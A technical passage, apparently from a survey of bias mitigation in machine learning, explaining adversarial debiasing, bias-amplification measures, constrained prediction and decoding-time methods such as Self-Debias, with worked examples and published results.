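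Whether to edit the vectors depends largely on whether the system can take an explicit rule. A chat model can follow a written instruction, at least some of the time. In 2016, word vectors typically went straight into a small classifier that couldn't take instructions, so editing the vectors was among the few options. The decision also depends on the system's purpose. A program that ranks job applicants doesn't need the link between "nurse" and "she", but the developer of software that flags sexist jokes has good reason to keep such associations, because the software has to recognise the stereotypes that make the jokes sexist.

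## What does adversarial training assume?

Adversarial training is meant to keep a protected attribute out of a model's representations while the model learns its task, whereas projection usually removes the attribute afterwards. A second network, called the adversary or discriminator, learns to predict the attribute from those representations, and the model learns to make that prediction fail.

Adversarial training assumes that bias enters during training, when the model learns to use information about the attribute. For example, if most of the African American English tweets in a sentiment classifier's training set are happy, the classifier might learn to treat the dialect as a sign of happiness. The method also assumes that if an adversary cannot predict the attribute from the model's representations, the model's output will not depend on it.

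The second assumption holds if no possible adversary can recover the attribute from the representations. When representations have the same distribution in two groups, so does any prediction computed from them, as Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) point out for medical imaging. In practice, a developer can test only some of the possible adversaries.

### Gradient reversal

Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, state the objective as

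min over θ_M, max over θ_D of  L(ŷ, y) − λ L(b̂, b)

Here θ_M stands for the model's parameters and θ_D for the adversary's. The model's prediction of the task label y is ŷ, the adversary's prediction of the protected attribute b is b̂, and L is a loss that grows as a prediction gets worse. The adversary affects only the second term, which has a minus sign, so it maximises the expression by making its own loss small. The model minimises the expression by making the task loss small and the adversary's loss large, and λ sets how much weight the adversary's loss gets.

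Networks learn from gradients, which show how a loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. A program computes the gradient at the output and passes it backwards through the layers. Gradient reversal adds one layer between the representation h and the adversary, and each round of training then works as follows:

1. The encoder, the part of the model that produces representations, turns a text into h, and the rest of the model predicts the task label from it.
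2. The reversal layer passes h on unchanged, and the adversary predicts the attribute.
3. The program updates the adversary in the normal way, so it gets better at its job.
4. When the adversary's gradient reaches the reversal layer on its way back, the layer multiplies it by −λ. The encoder adds the result to the gradient from the task.

Suppose that increasing one coordinate of h would raise the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.5. Normal training would push that coordinate down. With λ at 1, the encoder receives a gradient of −0.5 instead and pushes the coordinate up, which makes the attribute harder to predict. After training, the developer discards the adversary.

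Li and colleagues first tried this on part-of-speech tagging, using 600 sentences labelled with the writer's age and sex. The original tagger was right on 91.4% of words by people over 45 and 89.9% by people under 35. Adversarial training raised these figures to 92.3% and 92.0%. It also raised accuracy on African American Vernacular English, which the tagger had not trained on, from 71.7% to 77.0%. Li and colleagues suspect that the adversary made the tagger less likely to memorise the habits of particular writers.

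In a second experiment, a model predicted the star ratings of reviews from five countries. An adversary could predict the reviewer's country from the model's representations 53.4% of the time after ordinary training, but only 22.1% of the time after adversarial training, close to the 20% expected from random guessing. The F1 score for ratings hardly changed. However, the 22.1% came from the same adversary that had trained alongside the model.

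### Demographic parity and equalised odds

An adversary can also read the model's final prediction, which is how Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, set up theirs. They showed that the adversary's inputs determine which kind of fairness the model learns. Write Ŷ for the prediction, Y for the true label and Z for the group. Demographic parity requires that

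P(Ŷ = ŷ | Z = z)

be the same for every group z. Equalised odds requires that

P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y, Z = z)

be the same for every group, separately for each true label y. The table shows two imaginary programs that choose job applicants for interview from 100 men, 50 of them qualified, and 100 women, 20 of them qualified.

| Program | Group | Qualified people invited | Unqualified people invited | All invited |
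|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Men | 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 40 of 100 |
| A | Women | 20 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 40 of 100 |
| B | Men | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 45 of 100 |
| B | Women | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 24 of 100 |

Program A satisfies demographic parity, but it turns away ten qualified men and invites twenty unqualified women. Program B invites 80% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people in both groups, which satisfies equalised odds, but it invites nearly twice as many men as women. A program that made no mistakes would also satisfy equalised odds and violate demographic parity. Someone who thinks the "qualified" label reflects past discrimination may still prefer demographic parity.

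An adversary that receives only the model's prediction can infer an applicant's gender better than by guessing whenever men and women are invited at different rates. Preventing this requires equal invitation rates, which is demographic parity. If the adversary also receives the true label, it can already infer that a qualified applicant is probably a man. The model's prediction then helps only if it adds information about gender beyond the label, for instance because the model rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. Preventing this requires equalised odds. Training the adversary on qualified applicants alone gives a weaker criterion, equality of opportunity, which ignores how the model treats unqualified applicants.

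Zhang and colleagues prove that adversarial training works if the adversary is as good as possible. The best adversary's loss equals H(Z | Ŷ), the uncertainty about the group that remains once the prediction is known. This equals H(Z), the uncertainty without the prediction, only if the group and the prediction are independent. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model and adversary that converge will reach this independence, but the proof relies on assumptions about the loss that they admit most neural networks don't meet.

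Their training rule adds a term to gradient reversal. With L_P for the model's task loss and L_A for the adversary's loss, the program changes the model's weights in the direction opposite to

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

The last term has the same effect as gradient reversal. The middle term removes the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient. Suppose the model has two weights, ∇L_P is (1, 2), ∇L_A is (1, 0) and α is 0.5. Without the middle term, the weights move by a multiple of (−0.5, −2), which helps the adversary by lowering its loss. With the middle term, they move by a multiple of (0.5, −2), which raises the adversary's loss while still lowering the task loss.

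They tested the rule by training a model to predict from American census records whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The adversary received both the model's prediction and the true label.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners identified | 325 of 590 (55.1%) | 327 of 590 (55.4%) | 2,062 of 3,256 (63.3%) | 1,840 of 3,256 (56.5%) |
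| Others labelled high earners | 120 of 4,831 (2.5%) | 313 of 4,831 (6.5%) | 697 of 7,604 (9.2%) | 533 of 7,604 (7.0%) |
| Everyone labelled a high earner | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |

The model came close to equalised odds, and accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. It remained far from demographic parity, as expected, because a larger share of the men had high incomes. It equalised the rates by identifying only two more high-earning women while missing 222 more high-earning men. If the predicted label decided who got a loan, the fairer model would do almost nothing for the women who qualified. Equalised odds doesn't distinguish between helping one group and making things worse for the other.

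In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to complete analogies with word vectors. The adversary led it to subtract a direction similar to the gender direction, which is roughly what projection does. The model's top answer to "he is to doctor as she is to" was still "nurse", but "obstetrician" and "surgeon" replaced "nanny" and "maid" among the runners-up.

### What a fresh classifier recovered

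In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether an adversary's failure to predict a protected attribute means that the attribute is gone. They trained networks to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, using emojis as labels, or whether it mentioned another user. The protected attributes were the writer's race, gender and age, each with two values. They used dialect, either African American English or Standard American English, as a proxy for race. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time for every task and attribute.

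During adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50% and stayed there. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, or probe, to predict the attribute from its representations. The probe had the same design as the adversary and used the same training and test tweets.

| Task | Attribute | Probe accuracy, no adversary (%) | Probe accuracy, adversarial training (%) | Task accuracy, no adversary (%) | Task accuracy, adversarial training (%) |
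|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 | 64.7 |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 | 72.5 |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing in the first row, but only about a sixth of it for gender. The probe for race and sentiment was even more accurate on tweets not used in adversarial training, at 59.7%. Elazar and Goldberg also made a dataset in which race and sentiment were correlated. Adversarial training reduced the probe's accuracy on that dataset from 73.5% to 60.6%.

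A probe can outperform an identical adversary because the probe is trained on a fixed representation, while the adversary had to learn from one that kept changing. Suppose the encoder stores dialect as the sign of one coordinate, positive for African American English. Once the adversary has learned this rule, the encoder can make it fail by swapping the signs, although the coordinate still contains just as much information. The adversary then has to learn the new rule, and the encoder may change it again. The probe only has to learn the rule once. Real encoders are more complicated, but the example shows why an adversary's accuracy during training is a poor measure of how much dialect information remains.

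An adversary may also be too small to find a complicated pattern, or have too few examples to learn it. Elazar and Goldberg found that tweets from which their probes consistently identified the author's race contained rarer words than tweets on which the probes' predictions differed. Training may not have updated the vectors for those words often enough to remove the signal. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that an attribute could similarly be recovered outside language processing, and that removal is especially likely to be incomplete when the attribute is correlated with the task.

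Some of the original evidence was weaker than it looked. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, tested the gender and age probes on new data in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). On tweets by new authors from the same collection, the probes were still correct about 53.5% of the time after adversarial training. On other collections of tweets, blogs and reviews, they mostly did little better than guessing, and so did probes for the network trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned correlations specific to one sample, which would not bias the network's decisions on new text.

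That conclusion may go slightly too far. A probe trained on tweets could fail on blogs because blogs reveal gender in other ways, which a probe trained on blogs might detect. They also didn't retest race, where the original probes had recovered the most. Still, anyone who finds that a representation leaks an attribute should check the result on text from a different source.

### Several adversaries

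Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by enlarging it, increasing λ or using several adversaries at once. No setting was consistently best, and none removed the attribute completely. Five adversaries reduced the probe's accuracy on race and sentiment from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn the task. Setting λ to 5 also left sentiment accuracy at 50%. Similar difficulties led to *BLIND* (2022), a method that needs no demographic labels. Its developers first tried adversarial training and found it "highly unstable and impractical".

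Several adversaries may add little because they all learn the same clues. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, therefore penalise them for being alike. If H_i and H_j are matrices of the internal representations that two adversaries compute from the same texts, the penalty is

λ_diff Σ ‖H_iᵀH_j‖²

summed over all pairs of different adversaries. It is zero when their representations are at right angles, so each adversary has a reason to find a different trace of the attribute.

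The experiment used tweets in the same two dialects. In the training set, 80% of the tweets in African American English were happy and 80% of those in Standard American English were sad, while the test set was balanced. The two gaps in the table are the differences between the dialects in the share of positive examples and the share of negative examples that the classifier gets right. The last two columns show how often a linear probe could identify the dialect from the final hidden layer and from the model's output.

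| Method | Accuracy (%) | Positive gap | Negative gap | Dialect from hidden layer (%) | Dialect from output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 71.6 | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6 | 70.1 |
| INLP | 68.5 | 25.1 | 40.7 | 66.6 | 66.2 |
| One adversary | 74.3 | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Three adversaries | 74.1 | 12.0 | 31.8 | 85.3 | 63.2 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5 | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5 | 61.1 |

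The diverse adversaries cut the positive gap by about three-quarters, yet a probe could still predict the dialect from the hidden layer almost as easily as before. The projection method INLP hid much more of the dialect but left most of both gaps. In this experiment, the amount of dialect information in a representation was a poor indicator of how much the model relied on it. Adversarial training narrowed the gap without hiding the dialect, which its second assumption cannot explain. Han and colleagues attribute the remaining leakage partly to a pretrained encoder that they kept fixed.

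Accuracy rose because the test set was balanced. A classifier that had learned to treat dialect as a sign of sentiment made mistakes on that set, so discouraging the association improved accuracy. On a test set as skewed as the training data, the same change might have lowered accuracy. More adversarial pressure isn't always better, since the gaps began to grow again when λ was very large.

### Adversaries that see the label

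The gaps in that experiment compare people with the same true label, but an ordinary adversary isn't given that label and pushes the model towards demographic parity. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2022) removes this mismatch. Its adversary first passes the representation through two small networks, one shared by all examples and one specific to the example's true label, and adds the results. The adversary can then learn different signs of dialect in happy and sad tweets.

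The experiments used the tweets and a set of biographies labelled with 28 professions. For the biographies, the adversary had to predict one of four combinations of gender and economic status. Fairness here is 100 minus the average gap in correct predictions, so 100 is ideal. The table gives the fairest version of each method that lost no more than 5% of accuracy on a development set.

| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: fairness | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: fairness |
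|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 72.3 | 61.2 | 81.5 | 55.5 |
| One adversary | 68.1 | 92.9 | 77.2 | 62.0 |
| One adversary with labels | 70.3 | 95.2 | 77.6 | 63.7 |
| Diverse adversaries | 71.9 | 94.7 | 78.1 | 62.6 |
| Diverse adversaries with labels | 72.4 | 95.9 | 77.5 | 63.7 |

Labels helped a little in every case. On the biographies, the improvements of one or two points were no larger than the variation between training runs, and all the models stayed well below 100. A method that resampled the data during training, with no adversary, reached 61.8 there and lost only one point of accuracy. On the tweets, labels made a single adversary much more reliable, reducing the standard deviation of its accuracy from about 10 points to 0.5.

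Giving the adversary the label only as an extra input worked less well, with fairness scores of 93.7 on the tweets and 59.9 on the biographies. The adversary seems to need a separate rule for each label. Zhang and colleagues had allowed for this in their census experiment by multiplying the prediction by the label before passing it to the adversary.

None of these adversaries comes with a guarantee. *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders* (2022) combines an adversary with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn from the result, and proves a bound on how much the representation and any prediction made from it can reveal. The paper also found a serious error in two earlier attempts, whose guarantees were much weaker than their developers had thought.

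### Why full invariance costs accuracy

If the groups differ in how often the true label is positive, a model that satisfies demographic parity cannot be right about everyone. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculate the minimum cost. Let q₀ and q₁ be the shares of two groups whose true label is positive, and let p be the share of each that the model labels positive. A model that labels 40% of a group positive when the true figure is 50% must be wrong about at least 10% of them, so

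Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |q₀ − p| + |q₁ − p| ≥ |q₀ − q₁|

where Err₀ and Err₁ are the error rates in the two groups. Program A illustrates the limit. Half the men and a fifth of the women are qualified, so the error rates must add up to at least 30%, and they are 10% and 20%. The result applies to every model whose representations have the same distribution in both groups, however the developer achieved that. It doesn't apply to equalised odds, which a perfect model satisfies.

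A model that already makes many mistakes doesn't necessarily have to make more to equalize its predictions across groups. Zhao and Gordon trained networks on a version of the same census data, in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes. If a model labels equal shares of men and women high earners, its error rates for the two groups must therefore add up to at least 19.7%. Without an adversary, the two rates already added up to 27.5%. An adversary with a weight of 5 reduced the difference between the shares labelled high earners from 18.9 points to 3.2, while overall error rose only from 15.7% to 16.6%. A weight of 50 reduced the difference to 2.8 points but raised overall error to 20.1%. The gap between men's and women's error rates stayed at about 11 points throughout.

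*Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no sufficiently detailed representation can guarantee equalised odds for every task built on it, and that choosing the tasks in advance generally doesn't help. A developer who debiases an encoder for one task therefore has to test it again before using it for another.

### Adversaries in large models

Training an entire large language model against an adversary would take a lot of compute, and recent projects often attach the adversary to a single component. *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (2026) freezes all of a speech-accepting language model except the audio encoder, which has fewer than a billion parameters and is where information about the speaker's gender enters the model. The encoder's output is averaged into one vector and passed through a reversal layer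 to a gender classifier. Training uses 4,000 gender-balanced samples and keeps the normal language modelling loss to preserve the model's other abilities. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) leaves the large models unchanged and trains a small encoder on the embeddings from nine of them, with one output for a hiring score and another for gender.

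Speech researchers have also adopted diverse adversaries. *EMO-Debias* (2025) includes three of them in a comparison of methods for recognising emotion in speech. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) notes that standard gradient reversal treats every moment of a recording alike, although the clues to a speaker's group may be concentrated in a few moments. Some newer versions learn where to apply it.

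*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) tested adversarial training on a language model that writes summaries, measuring how much its exported vectors revealed about the gender in people's health records. The training reduced a probe's accuracy on the targeted vector from 76.9% to 70.0% (guessing would give 50%), and the summaries remained about as good. The protection covered only the vector the adversary had trained on, so any other vector from the same model would need its own test.

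## What if the bias appears when the model makes its predictions?

Some debiasing methods change only a model's predictions and leave its data, representations and training as they are. They assume that a model can amplify a modest skew in its data, so they correct the bias in its output.

Models that predict several related things at once are prone to this. An image classifier that has recognised cooking can guess that a blurred object is a spatula, because the two often go together, and can guess that a blurred cook is a woman for the same reason. Each guess is sensible if accuracy is the only aim, but together they can result in very few cooks being labelled as men. Shah and colleagues see this as a reason to take countermeasures seriously, because the model has added a skew of its own. This responds to critics who sometimes call debiasing cosmetic on the grounds that the underlying cause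 is biased language in society.

### Measuring bias amplification

In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao and colleagues measured amplification on two collections of photographs. For imSitu, from which they used 212 verbs and about 60,000 images, the model names the activity in a picture and who is doing it. For MS-COCO, the model predicts which of 66 kinds of object are present and whether the person is a man or a woman. The method also suits language tasks with several linked outputs, such as grammatical analysis.

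The bias score of an output o, such as "cooking", towards a group g is

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

where c counts how often the two occur together and the sum runs over all groups. Write b* for the score in the training data and b̃ for the score in the model's predictions. Amplification is b̃ − b* for the group that an output already leans towards, averaged over all outputs. In the secretary example, where the share of women rises from 80% to 90%, it is 0.10.

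On imSitu's development set, the average amplification was 0.050, and it rose to 0.072 for verbs that leaned at least 70% towards one gender in training. Men made up 40.2% of the people serving in the training images but 12.2% in the predictions. Among people tuning, the share of men rose from 87.8% to 100%. Fewer than half of the verbs showed any amplification, so the average reflects large changes in some of them.

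### Constraining the ratio

Zhao and colleagues' correction, Reducing Bias Amplification (RBA), keeps each ratio close to its training value:

b* − γ ≤ men / (men + women) ≤ b* + γ

Here "men" and "women" are the numbers predicted for a given verb or object, b* is the share of men in the training data, and the margin γ is 0.05. No single prediction can break such a limit, so the program has to choose all of them together. If f(yⁱ, i) is the model's score for giving answer yⁱ to input i, the task is to

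maximise Σ f(yⁱ, i) subject to A Σ yⁱ − b ≤ 0

where each row of A and b encodes one limit. Solving this exactly for thousands of images is difficult. Zhao and colleagues therefore use Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces each limit with a price λ for exceeding it:

L = Σ f(yⁱ, i) − Σ λⱼ (Aⱼ Σ yⁱ − bⱼ)

The program then works in rounds:

1. It sets every price to zero and lets the model predict as usual.
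2. It counts the predictions and calculates by how much they exceed each limit.
3. It changes each price to max(0, λ + η × excess), where the step size η is 0.1.
4. It subtracts the prices from the scores, predicts again for each input separately, and returns to step 2. It stops when every limit holds or after 100 rounds.

For the secretaries, the limits allow 75 to 85 predictions of "woman" in 100. The model starts with 90, which is 5 over the upper limit, so the penalty for exceeding that limit rises to 0.5. "Woman" now has to outscore "man" by more than 0.5 to remain the answer. Suppose it falls short in three sentences and those answers switch to "man", leaving 87. That is still 2 over the limit, so the penalty rises to 0.7. If two more sentences switch, the total is 85 and the program stops.

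The five sentences that switch are those in which the model preferred "woman" by the least. The constraint contains no information about which predictions were wrong, so a switch may correct a misidentified man or misidentify a woman. The results on the test sets fit this picture, with less amplification and almost no change in performance:

| Dataset | Method | Average amplification | Limits violated | Performance (%) |
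|---|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu | Original model | 0.042 | 149 | 24.14 |
| imSitu | With constraints | 0.025 | 102 | 24.01 |
| MS-COCO | Original model | 0.040 | 38 | 45.40 |
| MS-COCO | With constraints | 0.021 | 16 | 45.38 |

Performance is the accuracy of the predicted roles for imSitu and mean average precision, a measure of correct detection, for MS-COCO. The correction is far from complete. For cooking, it raised the predicted share of men only from 16% to 20%, compared with 33% in the training data. The solution is guaranteed to be the best one only if the program satisfies every limit, which Zhao and colleagues found hard to achieve. The method also worked less well where the training data leaned only slightly towards one gender, probably because it applies the same adjustment to every image, whatever the image contains.

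RBA needs a large batch of predictions, and it assumes that the new inputs resemble the training data. If half the secretaries in a new set of sentences were men, requiring the model to predict that 80% were women would introduce mistakes. A service that answers one request at a time has no batch to balance, although it could perhaps reuse score adjustments calculated on earlier requests.

### Eighty or fifty

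Constrained prediction keeps the model's predictions close to the ratio in the data, whereas counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) replaces that ratio with equal shares. The constraint moves the model's 90 predictions back towards 80 and allows 85. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out that defining bias as amplification removes the need to decide in advance what parity is, but that reducing amplification only brings bias down to the level already in the training set. The constraint therefore does little for someone who objects to the 80 itself.

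The mathematics does not require a target of 80. A developer could set b* to equal shares, but the result would differ from that of CDA. Suppose 80 of the 100 new sentences are clearly about women. A constraint centred on 50 allows at most 55 predictions of "woman", so the model must label at least 25 of the women as men. CDA sets no such quota. It removes a reason for the model to guess "woman" when a sentence is unclear, but the model can still label all 80 women correctly. An even split is therefore a more reasonable target for a model's general assumptions about secretaries than for its answers about particular ones.

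### Probabilities and forced choices

Requiring a model to give a single answer can amplify bias by itself. Suppose 100 sentences each mention a secretary without indicating gender, and a model assigns "woman" a probability of 0.84 in each. If it always outputs the more likely answer, it produces "woman" 100 times, although its probabilities imply only 84.

Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, investigated whether this explains all the amplification in imSitu. They calculated the bias score from the model's probabilities instead of its top predictions. Average amplification was 0.032 in the probabilities and 0.097 in the top predictions, so the model had already exaggerated the skew before it had to choose. (Their figure for top predictions is higher than Zhao and colleagues' on the same dataset, so the two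 papers' numbers are best not compared directly.)

Their correction looks for the distribution q that satisfies the limits while staying as close as possible to the model's own distribution p. Closeness here means a low Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The solution has the form

q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(−λ · φ(y))

where φ(y) records how much an answer pushes each ratio towards or past its limit and λ is again a list of prices. The program can apply the formula to each image separately once it has found the prices.

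To lower the probability of "woman" in the 100 secretary sentences from 0.84 to 0.80, the correction would multiply its odds by about 0.76. The probabilities would then match the training data, but the model would still output "woman" 100 times. Real images vary more than these sentences, so the correction does change some top predictions. On imSitu, it reduced amplification from 0.032 to −0.005 in the probabilities, but only from 0.097 to 0.067 in the top predictions. Accuracy barely changed, from 23.2% to 23.1%.

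It is less clear why the probabilities are skewed. They became more extreme as the model began to overfit, or fit the details of its training examples too closely. Jia and colleagues suspect that overfitting is one of the main causes of amplification but leave the question open.

### Problems with the measure

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, showed that Zhao and colleagues' measure can give the wrong answer when one group is much larger than the other. In MS-COCO, 56% of the people pictured with ovens are men, so the measure classes ovens as a male object. But men are about 71% of people in the dataset, so women are overrepresented among those pictured with ovens. The model exaggerated this overrepresentation by predicting too few men with ovens, and the measure recorded a 0.10 reduction in bias.

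The measure also mixes up errors in predicting objects with errors in predicting gender. The share of men among people predicted with keyboards rose from 0.70 to 0.83 because the model labeled 78% of the people in keyboard images as men, when 70% were. The model predicted keyboards too rarely in images of men, in 0.20% of them when the true figure was 0.32%. A developer who tried to reduce the bias by fixing the object detector would have missed the errors in the gender labels.

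Wang and Russakovsky therefore measure two directions separately. With A for the attribute, T for the task and hats for predictions, they compare

P(T̂ | A) with P(T | A), and P(Â | T) with P(A | T)

The first comparison detects gender influencing the predicted object, and the second detects the object influencing the predicted gender. Both measure an object's lean towards a group against that group's share of the whole dataset, and both count negative associations as well as positive ones. A later measure, *DPA* (2024), keeps the two directions but estimates them by training a model to predict the task from the attribute and vice versa.

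They also found a much simpler way to lower the original score. The MS-COCO model labelled 75.6% of images as showing men, when the true figure was 71.2%. They changed the cut-off for predicting "man" so that the overall share matched the data, and amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001, compared with 0.021 under Zhao and colleagues' constraints. Since Wang and Russakovsky criticise this score, the result is better evidence against the measure than for the new cut-off, but it does suggest trying a simple recalibration before a more elaborate method. They also question whether software should predict gender at all, since using "person" in captions avoids labelling someone a man because there is a keyboard in the image.

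Even a corrected measure depends on the baseline. Wang and Russakovsky had a version of BERT fill in pronouns for people in various occupations, then measured amplification in the same answers against three baselines. Amplification was 0.137 against equal numbers of "he" and "she", 0.037 against Wikipedia, which is part of BERT's training data, and −0.125 against US labour statistics.

A model can also treat groups unequally while barely amplifying bias. COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, showed almost no amplification at nearly every cut-off that Wang and Russakovsky tried, but it wrongly labelled people as high-risk at widely different rates in two racial groups. They conclude that measuring amplification suits tasks with known correct answers that a system ought to match. Reproducing the patterns in arrest records doesn't show that a tool is fair, because those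 records are a poor guide to who will commit a crime.

### Choosing words one at a time

Text generation rarely involves a fixed set of labels whose ratios a developer could constrain. Methods for generated text mostly change the decoding procedure instead, which turns the model's word probabilities into sentences.

The procedure for choosing words from a model's probabilities affects how biased the output is. Beam search keeps a handful of the likeliest partial sentences at each step and outputs the likeliest complete one. Sampling draws each word at random according to its probability. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (2020) reported that sampling recovered 35% of the cases of "she" in the reference translations, while beam search recovered only 4%. Beam search had to settle on one pronoun, and it nearly always chose the more common one. *To Diverge or Not to Diverge* (2024)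 found a similar preference for common grammatical patterns and attributed it to beam search itself rather than to the skew in the training data. However, the more varied translations that sampling produces tend to score lower on standard tests of quality.

The simplest intervention is to block a list of words. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, tested a list of 403 on GPT-2 XL, using prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. An automatic classifier checked the continuations for six problems, such as threats and profanity, and their average rate fell from 39.4% to 27.2%. The list included "sex" and "tied up", so it also blocked many harmless sentences. It also can't prevent biased statements made entirely of ordinary words, such as "women are bad at maths".

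Constrained beam search is more precise. In *First the Worst*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) used it to correct gender in translations from English. Their system first translates a sentence, then lists versions of the translation that differ only in grammatical gender. For example, the Spanish "el médico" (the doctor) can also become "la médica". The same model then scores these versions. The system works out whom the pronoun in the English sentence refers to and picks the highest-scoring version in which that person's gender matches the pronoun.

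The table gives the percentage of people whose gender is translated correctly in WinoMT, a set of English sentences about people in various jobs. The number of candidates is how many translations the beam search keeps.

| Method | Candidates | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 4 | 60.1 | 47.8 | 47.5 |
| Choosing by pronoun | 4 | 65.9 | 52.6 | 51.3 |
| Gender variants, then choosing by pronoun | 4 | 76.4 | 53.9 | 53.6 |
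| Gender variants, then choosing by pronoun | 20 | 81.8 | 63.5 | 62.8 |

Scores for general translation quality hardly changed. Generating the variants without checking the pronoun didn't help (59.1% for German with four candidates), because the model still ranked its original choice highest. The model could often produce better translations, but ordinary decoding didn't select them.

This method avoids the dispute over 50 and 80 because the English pronoun determines the right answer. When the English sentence doesn't reveal a person's gender, the method needs that information from elsewhere, such as an earlier sentence or the user. Saunders and colleagues also simulated translations with new gender-neutral forms by inserting placeholders, and their system selected the right version 92% of the time. The system could select that version only because they had added it to the list themselves.

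### Self-Debias

Schick and colleagues proposed a method that relies on the model's own ability to recognise undesirable text and needs neither a word list nor training examples. They tested this ability by asking models whether a passage contained, for example, a threat. GPT-2 XL's answers matched those of an automatic classifier 72.7% of the time and the largest T5 model's 87.3%, while the smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance.

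Self-Debias computes the probability of each possible next word w twice. The first calculation uses the original text x. The second puts a sentence in front of x announcing that the text has the undesirable quality y, which makes words with that quality more likely. The difference is

Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | x, y)

and the new probability is

p̃(w) ∝ α(Δ(w)) · p(w | x)

where α is 1 if Δ is zero or positive and exp(λΔ) if it is negative. The constant λ sets the strength of the correction. To suppress several qualities at once, the program uses the lowest Δ for each word.

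Suppose the text is "The new secretary is very", the quality is sexism, and only three words can follow:

| Next word | Original | With "sexist" introduction | Δ | After, λ = 10 | After, λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| organised | 0.30 | 0.22 | +0.08 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| busy | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.01 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| pretty | 0.20 | 0.27 | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

With λ at 50, the probability of "pretty" falls almost to zero. The method also penalises "busy", because its probability happened to rise slightly in the second calculation, and "busy" becomes less likely relative to "organised". Schick and colleagues acknowledge that the method often penalises harmless words too heavily. Words with no penalty keep their probabilities relative to one another.

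Schick and colleagues give two main reasons for provoking the bias and subtracting it instead of asking the model directly to avoid it. The first is that models of the time handled negation badly. The second is that a text introduced as "not racist" is probably about race in some way, so the direct request would shift the probability of every word. Newer chat models follow instructions to avoid bias much more readily, so the first reason matters less now.

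At its strongest tested setting, Self-Debias reduced the rate of flagged continuations by more than half, but it has structural limits. It judges each word only by what comes before it, so it can reject a word that the rest of the sentence would have made harmless. It needs an extra calculation for every quality on the list. It also relies on the model's own associations, so it doesn't penalise a stereotype that the model doesn't associate with the word "sexist". One advantage is that users can choose the qualities, so a crime writer could suppress racism but keep the violence.

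### Experts, anti-experts and judges

Other methods get the comparison from separate models. Gallegos and colleagues describe one that uses two small language models, an expert trained on non-toxic text and an anti-expert trained on toxic text. With p⁺ and p⁻ for their probabilities, the main model's probability for each word becomes

p̃(w) ∝ p(w) · (p⁺(w) / p⁻(w))^α

where α again sets the strength. If α is 1 and a word has a probability of 0.02 under the expert and 0.08 under the anti-expert, its probability falls to a quarter before rescaling. The large model needs no further training. *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2024) applies small experts to social bias and notes that a developer can inspect how the probabilities shift for any prompt. The same feature makes these methods easy to misuse, since someone who swaps the expert and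 the anti-expert gets a system that favours toxic text.

All of these methods need the main model's word probabilities, which companies often don't release. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using a separate judge to score each proposed word for bias and fluency. If a word fails, the main model proposes another, until one passes or the attempts run out. The paper tests the method on 200 fill-in prompts, half in English and half in Urdu, and on short passages of free writing. Checking every word is likely to make long texts slow and expensive to produce.

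### How filters suppress minority dialects

A method that removes bad words or sentences can be no fairer than its definition of "bad". *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tests four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. One fine-tunes the model on non-toxic comments. Another, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations as it writes. GeDi combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on labelled comments. The last generates ten continuations and keeps the one a classifier rates least toxic.

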